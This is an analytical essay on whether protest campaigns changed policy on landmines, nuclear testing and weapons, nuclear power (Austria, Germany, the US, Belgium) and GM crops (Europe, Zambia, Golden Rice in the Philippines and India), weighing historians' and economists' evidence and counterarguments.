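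Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the treaty, if a country is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The drafters wrote this rule to stop governments from dropping the ban when they most wanted mines. Ukraine instead told the UN in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the fighting ended. Members have no right to do that, according to the Canadian, UN and legal opinions that Global Rift cites. UN News (2025) also mentions signs of new Ukrainian mine use, including mines apparently dropped by drones.

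By late 2026 the treaty had 162 members, because Lebanon had joined while the five were leaving. The withdrawals did more damage than the membership count shows, since the countries that left are among those most likely to need to defend a border. Finland had destroyed about a million mines under the treaty by the end of 2015, but its government now plans to buy more. If it does, the treaty will have kept Finland without a stockpile for little more than a decade. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns that the purchase threatens decades of humanitarian progress.

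### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The first mass movement against nuclear weapons grew out of fear of nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew later died. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a test-ban appeal signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St Louis found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in children's milk teeth they had collected, a result that families with no opinion about nuclear strategy could understand.

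The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated. No treaty required the moratorium, and the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a long series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Talks on a complete ban then stalled over verification, because outsiders could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake and the two sides disagreed about how many inspections to allow. In August 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, so nobody had to admit inspectors.

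The historian Lawrence Wittner, whose three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb* is the fullest account of the movement, gives it much of the credit for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Campaigners had made fallout a political problem for every government that tested nuclear weapons. One of them, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the agreement, then helped organise the public campaign that preceded the Senate's approval by 80 votes to 19. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, and each had other reasons to want a treaty, including the hope of making it harder for more countries to get the bomb.

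The treaty reduced fallout, which had been the public's main complaint. France and China did not sign and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but on a much smaller scale. The arms race continued because the treaty's wording allowed the governments that signed to move their tests underground. The United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. The movement then shrank. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), counts the treaty among the reasons Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons, since it dealt with the fallout that had been found in their children's teeth.

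### The freeze movement and Reagan

The movement returned in the early 1980s with a simpler demand. Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that held statewide votes. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it and the freeze never became policy.

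Yet Ronald Reagan, who entered office in 1981 promising a military build-up, signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Historians still argue about whether the protesters contributed to the treaty.

Wittner thinks the protests influenced the Reagan administration, which he says feared losing public support for its weapons programmes at home and in Western Europe, where crowds of hundreds of thousands were protesting against new American missiles. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel those missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs, partly in response to the European protests, and some of his officials expected Moscow to refuse. The offer became the basis of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Congress also limited the MX, a new long-range missile, to 50 of the 100 that Reagan wanted.

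Reagan's defenders draw the opposite lesson. The Western European governments accepted the missiles in 1983 despite the protests, and the Soviet negotiators who walked out in response came back in 1985. The defenders argue that a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and the West with nothing to trade for them. In their view, the protesters weakened the Western position, and the treaty came about because governments held firm.

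Other historians give less weight to both. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change in Reagan's policy to January 1984, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. She stresses the war scares of autumn 1983, when Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack.

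Fischer's date of January 1984 is too early for Gorbachev to deserve all the credit, but it does not settle how much the protesters mattered, because it was also the start of an election year. The most defensible claim for the freeze movement is that it made refusing to negotiate politically harder and probably reduced one missile programme. The large cuts needed a Soviet leader who would accept them, and by the time they came the movement was well past its peak.

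### The treaty that no nuclear power joined

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, copied the landmine campaign's methods. It concentrated on what the weapons do to people, worked with willing governments and avoided the disarmament forums where nuclear states had a veto. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The only vote against came from the Netherlands, a NATO member whose parliament had pressed the government to attend. Countries that join may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another country's. The treaty came into force in January 2021.

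The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had no visible effect on arsenals. The nine nuclear-armed states together have about 12,000 warheads and are modernising them. Every member of the treaty had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons. Two members, South Africa and Kazakhstan, once had nuclear weapons on their territory but gave them up in the 1990s.

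There is some evidence that the treaty influenced investors. In 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing the treaty among its reasons. ICAN's *At Great Cost* (2025) counted 260 financial institutions that still invested in such companies, down from 287 a year earlier, but the value of their investments had risen. The drop in the number of investors is a real change in norms, but it does little to the companies if the remaining investors buy the shares. The companies' main customers are also governments, which will pay regardless.

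The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that the 75 members, 26 countries that had signed but not ratified, and 46 observers took part. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The conference adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, the members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also asked nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control as they adopt AI.

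The most practical decision was to have a UN-run programme match communities harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests with governments and organisations that offer help. The members put off creating an international trust fund, so the programme depends on voluntary offers.

Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, said the conference had already influenced nuclear states. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its tests the week before, and France had just widened its compensation law. The timing is consistent with her claim, but test veterans and Polynesian campaigners had been pressing those governments for decades. Both steps deal with past tests and do not restrict current weapons.

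### Can stigma bind countries that want the weapon?

Supporters of these treaties know that the major powers will not sign soon. They expect a ban to influence countries that have not signed by stigmatizing the weapon. They argue that once most of the world treats a weapon as illegitimate, a government will lose allies, investors and support at home if it owns the weapon, and far more if it uses it.

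The best evidence for this comes from *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), political scientist Nina Tannenwald's study of why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation does not explain every case, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and later fought North Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which could strike back with nuclear weapons. In the records of American decisions, Tannenwald found officials who treated nuclear use as morally unacceptable, or at least as politically ruinous. Some officials resented the taboo. Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained about it in 1953 and wanted to break it down, which suggests it had some force. Tannenwald credits the antinuclear movement with much of the taboo's growth.

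Other scholars doubt that the restraint goes so deep. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul argues that leaders follow the tradition largely to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent, and that they might drop it if the stakes were high enough. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans about an imaginary war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but save the lives of about 20,000 American soldiers. Most respondents approved of the strike. That result is hard to reconcile with a taboo that most citizens share, although the survey may not predict what people would accept in a real war, and presidents do not base such decisions on polls.

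Tannenwald's findings also give the 2017 treaty less support than its advocates sometimes suggest. The taboo she describes is against using nuclear weapons, and it grew without any treaty banning their use, while governments were building tens of thousands of them. Her work shows that stigma can restrain a powerful state, but not that a treaty can create that stigma or extend it to possessing the weapons.

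Sceptics reply that such treaties bind only countries that had little use for the weapon. The landmine withdrawals strongly support this, since five governments left the treaty once they thought they might need mines. Even the treaty's original success owed something to the low military value of mines. A 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, supported by serving and retired officers, concluded that antipersonnel mines had rarely decided a battle.

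But the sceptics' claim, in its simple form, is wrong about landmines. Angola, Cambodia and Colombia joined the Ottawa Convention even though their armies had fought wars with mines, and Finland destroyed a stockpile that many of its officers wanted to keep. The United States stopped exporting mines and largely stopped using them without joining. The convention evidently constrained governments that placed some value on mines, at least until they began to fear invasion.

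The sceptics have a stronger case with the nuclear treaty, because no member has given up a nuclear weapon or a nuclear ally's protection to join. One would look for such an effect in countries where politicians openly discuss acquiring or hosting nuclear weapons, such as South Korea and Poland, but neither has signed.

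## Nuclear power

Campaigners in Austria stopped a completed nuclear plant from ever starting, and the German movement helped to close 17 reactors that had supplied about a quarter of the country's power. They did so even though a finished reactor can produce electricity for decades at a low running cost. Electricity is also harder to do without than biological weapons or landmines, which governments gave up partly because their armies could manage without them.

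### Austria's unused power station

Austria's parliament unanimously approved the country's first nuclear plant, and construction began in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. The plant was supposed to supply about 10% of Austria's electricity. In 1976 the government started a campaign to teach the public about the benefits and safety of nuclear power, but the campaign set off a national argument, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. The opponents were an unusual mix of conservatives, left-wing activists, conservationists and engineers.

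Austrian Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum for 5 November 1978, when the Zwentendorf nuclear plant was ready to start. Just under 50.5% voted against starting it, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. He stayed, and won a bigger majority the following year. The margin was so small that the protesters could have decided the result by changing very few minds. In the western province of Vorarlberg, where the local campaign was strong, 85% voted no.

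Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended serious attempts to lift the ban, which has been part of the constitution since 1999. But Austrians still needed electricity, and in 1987 a power station opened at nearby Dürnrohr that used the power lines meant for the reactor and burned coal for about three decades.

### From Wyhl to the Bundestag

In February 1975 builders began work on a reactor at Wyhl, a village in south-west Germany. Local winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would change the weather over their vineyards. Protesters occupied the site, and after police removed them, more than 20,000 people reoccupied it. They stayed for months while the dispute went through the courts, and the reactor was never built.

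The occupation at Wyhl inspired others, but police learned to defend building sites and the utilities finished most of their plants. The movement then turned to elections. Activists founded the Green party in 1980 with opposition to nuclear power as one of its main causes, and it entered the Bundestag, the national parliament, in 1983. After Chernobyl spread fallout over Germany, the Social Democrats, who had supported reactors while in government, also called for a phase-out. The Greens and Social Democrats formed a government in 1998, and a Green environment minister took charge of reactor safety.

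The German Greens had to compromise to use their influence. The government negotiated with the utilities, and a law of April 2002 banned new plants but gave each existing one a quota of electricity to produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. The last reactors would close in the early 2020s, which many activists thought was far too slow.

Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, by twelve years on average. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days, Merkel ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down. Later that month her party lost the election in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, after governing it for almost six decades, and a Green became the state's premier. In June the Bundestag voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Russia's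 invasion of Ukraine caused a gas shortage, so the government let the last three run until April 2023.

Fukushima explains the timing of Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power, but France and Britain kept their reactors after the same disaster. Germany already had a Green party that was taking votes from the government, and its parliament had passed a phase-out law before. Earlier protests had produced both the party and the law, so Harrison's estimate that protest added 10 to 30 percentage points to the chance of the phase-out looks low if it is meant to include their effects.

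### What replaced the reactors

The best-known estimate of what the closures cost comes from *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from German power plants to predict each plant's output from demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and the limits of the transmission network (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). They ran the model once with the phase-out and once as if the closed reactors had kept operating, and took the difference as the effect of the policy. Comparing coal use before and after 2011 would not have isolated that effect, because demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power had changed too.

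Their 2019 working paper uses data up to 2017. The yearly averages below come from Winters, *The Unintended Consequences of Germany’s Nuclear Phase Out*, and are in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. Net imports are negative because Germany sold more electricity abroad than it bought.

| Source | With phase-out | Without phase-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
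| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |

Coal replaced about 65% of the nuclear power Germany lost, and changes in trade another 19%. Only the trade figure could include displacement, where foreign reactors take over from German ones. Nearly all the rest came from fuels that pollute more than nuclear power. A campaign against a technology can therefore succeed completely, with little displacement, and still do harm if people replace the technology with something worse.

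The working paper estimated that this extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, roughly 900 of them through hard coal. It put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths. That implies a value of over $7 million per death, and a lower value would make the total much lower.

In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the phase-out's cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, after extending the data to 2019 and allowing for the possibility that the phase-out had encouraged investment in renewables. The working paper had used the same renewables figures with and without the phase-out. Their main result was still that coal and imports replaced most of the nuclear power and that deaths from air pollution were the largest cost.

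Other estimates of the total damage vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gases. WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, gives about 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes by March 2026 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). WePlanet's figures are about four times as high, which shows how much the estimates depend on the period covered and on what each author assumes would have happened without the phase-out. All these death counts are statistical estimates based on pollution levels, because doctors cannot trace a particular death to a particular power station.

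### The case for the phase-out

Defenders of the phase-out point out that German coal use fell while the reactors were closing. According to the Austrian climate ministry's paper *Nuclear and Coal Phaseout*, renewables produced 167 TWh more in 2023 than in 2010, while nuclear produced 133 TWh less and fossil fuels 150 TWh less. Falling consumption made up much of the difference. By 2025, lignite plants were generating about as much electricity as in 1961, and hard coal plants about as much as in 1952, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *German Public Electricity Generation in 2025* (2026).

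These figures show that Germany did not burn more coal after the phase-out than before it, and Jarvis and colleagues did not claim that it did. They compared the real Germany with one that built the same wind and solar farms but kept its reactors, where the new renewable power would have replaced more coal. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* explains this point well but overstates the difference, saying Germany would have burned a third less coal. The working paper's numbers imply 24% less hard coal and 12% less coal overall.

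Without its anti-nuclear movement, Germany may not have had the political support to expand renewables. The coalition that passed the 2002 phase-out had also passed the renewable energy law of 2000, which guaranteed wind and solar producers a fixed price for 20 years. Many of the same voters and activists wanted both. If the fight against nuclear power built support for renewables, the movement deserves credit for some of the coal that renewables replaced. That would not show that closing the reactors was necessary, because the government could have kept the renewable energy law and let the plants run longer.

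The closures also reduced the risk of an accident. If a severe accident would cost Germany €500 billion, the closures would have to prevent one about every 60 to 170 years to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Worldwide, there have been two disasters on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany had closed by the end of 2017 would have one every thousand years. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and some people would pay a lot to avoid even a remote chance of having to evacuate a city. Still, the gap is large enough to support the economists' view that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger significantly to justify the closures on cost.

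Waste is a weaker argument for closing existing plants early. Closing them prevents further waste, but Germany still has to find a permanent site for the waste its reactors produced over half a century.

The plants' age also complicates the estimates. By 2011 the operators had used about two-thirds of the electricity quotas in the 2002 law, according to BMK. Most of the reactors would have closed by the early 2020s even if Merkel had never changed the policy, so much of the long-term cost comes from the 2002 law rather than the vote after Fukushima. But the law's 32-year limit was a political compromise. The last three German reactors were about 35 years old when they closed, while Belgium ran one for 50 years and American regulators have licensed many for 60.

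The energy researcher Mark Delucchi told Grist that the study addressed a fairly obvious question, since everyone already knew coal probably did more harm than nuclear power. He thought it more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Jarvis replied that the German debate had been about prices and carbon emissions, with little attention to air pollution. The public also seemed untroubled by the trade-off, since 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites.

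### Costs and campaigners in the United States

In Germany, politicians closed nuclear plants that were already built and paid for. Elsewhere, the industry declined mostly because utilities stopped building new plants, and it is much less clear that campaigners caused this.

The order of events in the United States suggests that campaigns against nuclear power were not the main cause of the decline in reactor orders. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for three decades. Orders had already collapsed by 1977, when police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the Seabrook site in New Hampshire, two years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates were high, and plants were taking longer and costing more to build.

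Campaigners may have caused some of those higher costs by suing, challenging licences and pushing for stricter safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Eash-Gates and colleagues, attributes over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. It found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. Some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the study does not rule out that campaigners also contributed to the soft costs.

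The industry's later attempt to recover is better evidence that cost alone was enough to stop new construction, because it had government support and faced much less protest. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two more in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

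American campaigners defeated some plants. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion, but the county government refused to help plan for an evacuation, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant before it had sold any power commercially. The United States never adopted a national phase-out, however, and it still has more reactors than any other country. Zwentendorf, Shoreham and the German closures are much stronger evidence of what campaigns can do than the long list of cancelled American orders.

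### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Belgium has gone furthest in abandoning a phase-out. Its 2003 law required all seven reactors to close, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government arranged to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the law, including its ban on new plants. The reactors' owner, the French company Engie, still shut two older ones permanently later that year, as it had planned, leaving five of the seven closed.

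The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven reactors, extend the operation of existing ones and build more. Talks with Engie have missed two deadlines, and the two sides still disagree on price. Their new target is 12 December 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared laws to force a sale if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The government has also stopped the dismantling of the closed reactors. Critics quoted in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Belgiens riskante Wende in der Atompolitik* worry about safety and costs in the billions.

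Taiwan finished its phase-out in May 2025, when its last reactor closed. In a referendum that August, a large majority of voters supported restarting the reactor, but too few people voted yes for the measure to pass.

In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz regards the phase-out as a "strategic mistake", yet his government does not plan to bring conventional reactors back (Nam and Gabbatiss, 2026, *Wind and solar power overtake fossil fuels in Germany for first time*). The far-right AfD party proposed a restart in March 2026, the Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026) reported. That June, former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government that restarting reactors was technically feasible (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*). No German reactor has restarted, and restarting one becomes more expensive as crews dismantle the plants.

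## Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. Most are soya, maize, cotton or rapeseed plants that tolerate a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. American farmers began growing them widely in 1996. European campaigners drove them out of most supermarket food within about three years, largely by putting pressure on shops, which could act without the laws and referendums that opponents of nuclear power had needed.

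### How the shops turned

The first GM food in British supermarkets sold well. In 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway introduced a purée made from GM tomatoes, which they labelled clearly and priced below the ordinary kind. Bruening and Lyons (2000), in *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato*, put its sales at more than 1.8 million cans, but demand fell sharply in late 1998.

By then the British public had less reason to trust official assurances about food. In March 1996 the government had admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. Later that year American exporters began shipping GM and ordinary soybeans mixed together. Soya was in a large share of processed food, so shoppers lost the choice they had had with the purée. Then in August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory.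 The Royal Society judged the work flawed the following year, but newspapers were already campaigning against "Frankenstein food".

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer announced they would do the same in March 1999, and Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé followed that spring. The sociologist Rachel Schurman argues in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004) that the structure of the industry made it vulnerable to campaigns. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries and competed on the reputation of their own brands. They also gained almost nothing from GM ingredients, because the benefits went to seed companies and farmers. Once one chain had promised to remove the ingredients, the others had to explain to customers why they would not do the same.

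### The halt in approvals and the trade ruling

The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law imposed this moratorium. Approvals needed the support of member governments, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU passed those rules in 2003, and the following year the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

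BSE would have made governments cautious even without a campaign, and GM crops offered little to most European farmers, because the insects that GM maize resists were a serious problem only in some regions. Both points are consistent with Harrison's estimate that protest deserves a large share of the credit for the moratorium, but not all of it.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU in 2003. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, and that six member states had banned individual GM products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it accepted that the EU could require approval before sale. The ruling changed little because approvals had already resumed, and because trade law binds governments, so supermarkets could keep refusing GM ingredients as long as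 their customers wanted them to.

Several governments also kept their bans on growing GM crops. In 2015 the EU gave these bans a firmer legal basis, with a law that lets a member state forbid cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. Governments no longer had to show a danger to health or the environment. By that October, seventeen countries and parts of two others, Belgium and the United Kingdom, had opted out. France and Germany had banned the only available GM maize years earlier, so for them the new law mainly protected existing bans.

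### What Europe grows and what it imports

Farmers worldwide now plant more than 200 million hectares of GM crops. EU farmers plant well under 100,000 hectares, or less than 0.05% of the total, almost all in Spain with a little in Portugal. The Philippines had 741,000 hectares of GM maize in 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). EU farmers can still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt.

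Yet the EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mainly to feed animals. Most of it comes from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soybeans are GM. At about three tonnes per hectare, growing that much takes around 10 million hectares, more than a hundred times the area of GM crops in the EU.

Europe's imports of GM feed are only partly a case of displacement. Europe imported soya for its animals before GM varieties existed, and the maize its farmers refused would not have replaced it. Feed is better described as an exception to the refusal. European law requires no GM label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, so most shoppers are unaware of the connection. The soya protein in animal feed was also more expensive to replace than the soya oil in biscuits. Several of the largest British supermarket chains had promised that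 their own-brand chickens would eat non-GM feed, but they dropped the promise in 2013, saying that they could no longer find enough of it.

Some research moved out of Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because too many Europeans opposed the technology. But European refusal slowed some crops elsewhere. Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-tolerant wheat in 2004 after North American farmers and millers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject it. In 2020 Argentina became the first country to approve a GM wheat.

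### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 a drought left millions of people in southern Africa short of food, and the United States sent maize that included GM grain. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted it only if it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant it. Zambia refused even the milled maize. President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison, and a team of Zambian scientists who had toured the United States, Europe and South Africa advised him to keep the ban.

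The political scientist Robert Paarlberg, in *Starved for Science* (2008), holds European governments and campaign groups largely responsible for such decisions in Africa. Zambian officials worried about losing European customers if GM maize spread into local fields. But milling the maize would have prevented it from spreading, so this worry cannot fully explain the refusal. The officials also said that nobody had tested whether GM maize was safe for people who, like many Zambians but unlike Americans, ate maize at almost every meal.

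The World Food Programme found other grain, and the mass starvation many people had predicted did not happen. Zambia's refusal still delayed food for hungry people and made it more expensive to deliver. Donors paid much of the extra cost, which made refusing easier for Zambia's government than for a country that had to buy its own replacement grain.

### Golden Rice in the Philippines

Golden Rice is genetically modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind young children and make them more likely to die of infections. *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* reports that 2 million Filipino children under five, or 15.5%, have the deficiency. A cup of the cooked rice could supply 30–50% of a young child's average vitamin A requirement.

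Golden Rice lacked the features that made other GM crops easy to attack. Its inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, arranged for poor farmers to use it without paying licence fees, and it was meant to benefit the people who ate it. Campaigners opposed it anyway, and in 2013 protesters tore up a trial field in the Philippines. Three years later, 133 Nobel laureates asked Greenpeace to stop opposing the rice, according to *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*.

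The Philippine government permitted commercial growing of Golden Rice in July 2021. It hoped to have 500,000 hectares planted by 2028, according to Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient-rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023). In October 2022 Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace Southeast Asia asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and the court sent the case to the Court of Appeals. In April 2024 the appeals court revoked the permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

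Opponents fear that the rice would spread into traditional varieties and leave farmers dependent on others for seed. They also argue that poor children lack many nutrients, so a more varied diet would help them more than one vitamin. PAN Asia Pacific's *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines ‘inspiring’* recommends farming without such technologies. In *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists signed* (2024), the Philippine science academy, NAST PHL, replied that the court's decision "unnecessarily delays its overdue innovations". The weakest part of the ruling is its standard of proof, because no new crop could meet a demand for full certainty if courts applied it literally.

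PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local version, has appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case, the ban remained in force, and government projects to distribute the rice had stopped. The campaign has so far stopped two crops but has not turned the government against the technology. The country continued to plant GM maize, most of which feeds animals, and in April 2026 it approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial growing, as ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports.

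### What the delay may have cost in India

The best-known estimate of the harm from opposing Golden Rice is for India, which has never approved the crop. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used a real-option model. Like the model in *Technology Speed Limits*, it weighs what people learn by waiting against the benefits they delay. Under this model, a government should approve the crop once its benefits are sufficiently larger than the costs the government perceives.

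India had not approved Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that the perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year for about a decade to justify the wait. They estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years because of the delay.

Health economists who discount future years often count a young child's death as roughly 30 lost years. By that count, the figure would be equivalent to fewer than 50,000 deaths, not the 1.4 million that people sometimes take it to mean. The $199 million represents whatever kept the government from approving the rice, not money that anyone spent or lost. Wesseler and Zilberman interpret it as a measure of the opposition's power.

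That interpretation depends on their assumption that Golden Rice was available from the early 2000s, which is doubtful. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much better one arrived only in 2005. When Indian breeders then bred one of the improved versions into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, the plants were stunted and pale and yielded poorly, because the added DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes (Bollinedi et al., 2017). Even if the Indian government had been eager to approve the crop, farmers would have had nothing worth planting for much of that decade.

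In *Regulation must be revolutionized* (2010), Potrykus blames regulation for much of the delay, arguing that the rules for GM crops added years of work without making anyone safer. Approval was so expensive that developers had to choose a single genetic version early, and the one they chose turned out badly. If he is right, the campaigns that helped make the rules strict indirectly caused some of the technical trouble.

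Delay also does less harm when children receive vitamin A capsules or fortified food, because they gain less from the rice. The Indian estimate is therefore probably too high as a measure of the harm opponents caused. These other remedies have not solved the problem, at least in the Philippines, where the deficiency rate barely improved in a decade despite both. The Philippine ruling is clearer evidence that refusal can do harm, because the court stopped a crop that already had a permit, although nobody has yet shown how much the rice improves children's health in ordinary use.

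### Europe's rules on gene-edited plants

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding DNA from another species. In 2018, in a case brought by a French farmers' union and other groups, the EU's Court of Justice held that plants made with these newer methods fell under the 2001 GM law. Laws that campaigners had won against earlier GM crops now also covered gene-edited ones, and anyone who wanted lighter rules had to get new EU legislation passed.

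That took eight years. The new regulation became law in June 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, the old GM rules cover gene-edited plants. The new regulation divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. In this category, breeders may delete any amount of DNA, but they may make only a limited number of changes and may insert or replace only stretches of up to 20 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), unless the new material comes from plants that they could have crossed anyway. Other gene-edited plants fall into category 2.

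| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Plants with genes from unrelated species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and authorisation | No, only a check that the plant qualifies | Yes, sometimes with less data | Yes |
| GM label on food | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label on seed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countries can opt out of cultivation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming | No | No | No |

These rules still reflect the old refusal. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide, traits that campaigners had fought since the 1990s, cannot enter category 1, however small the change. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) gives other reasons for this exclusion, including resistant weeds and harm to pollinators, so the campaigns may not be the only cause. But Verfassungsblog's *New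 Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), a legal analysis that welcomes the reform, also attributes the Commission's caution to political resistance. GMWatch's *Review 606*, from a campaign group, concedes that the industry won its case on new techniques but notes that the industry could not roll back the restrictions on older GM crops.

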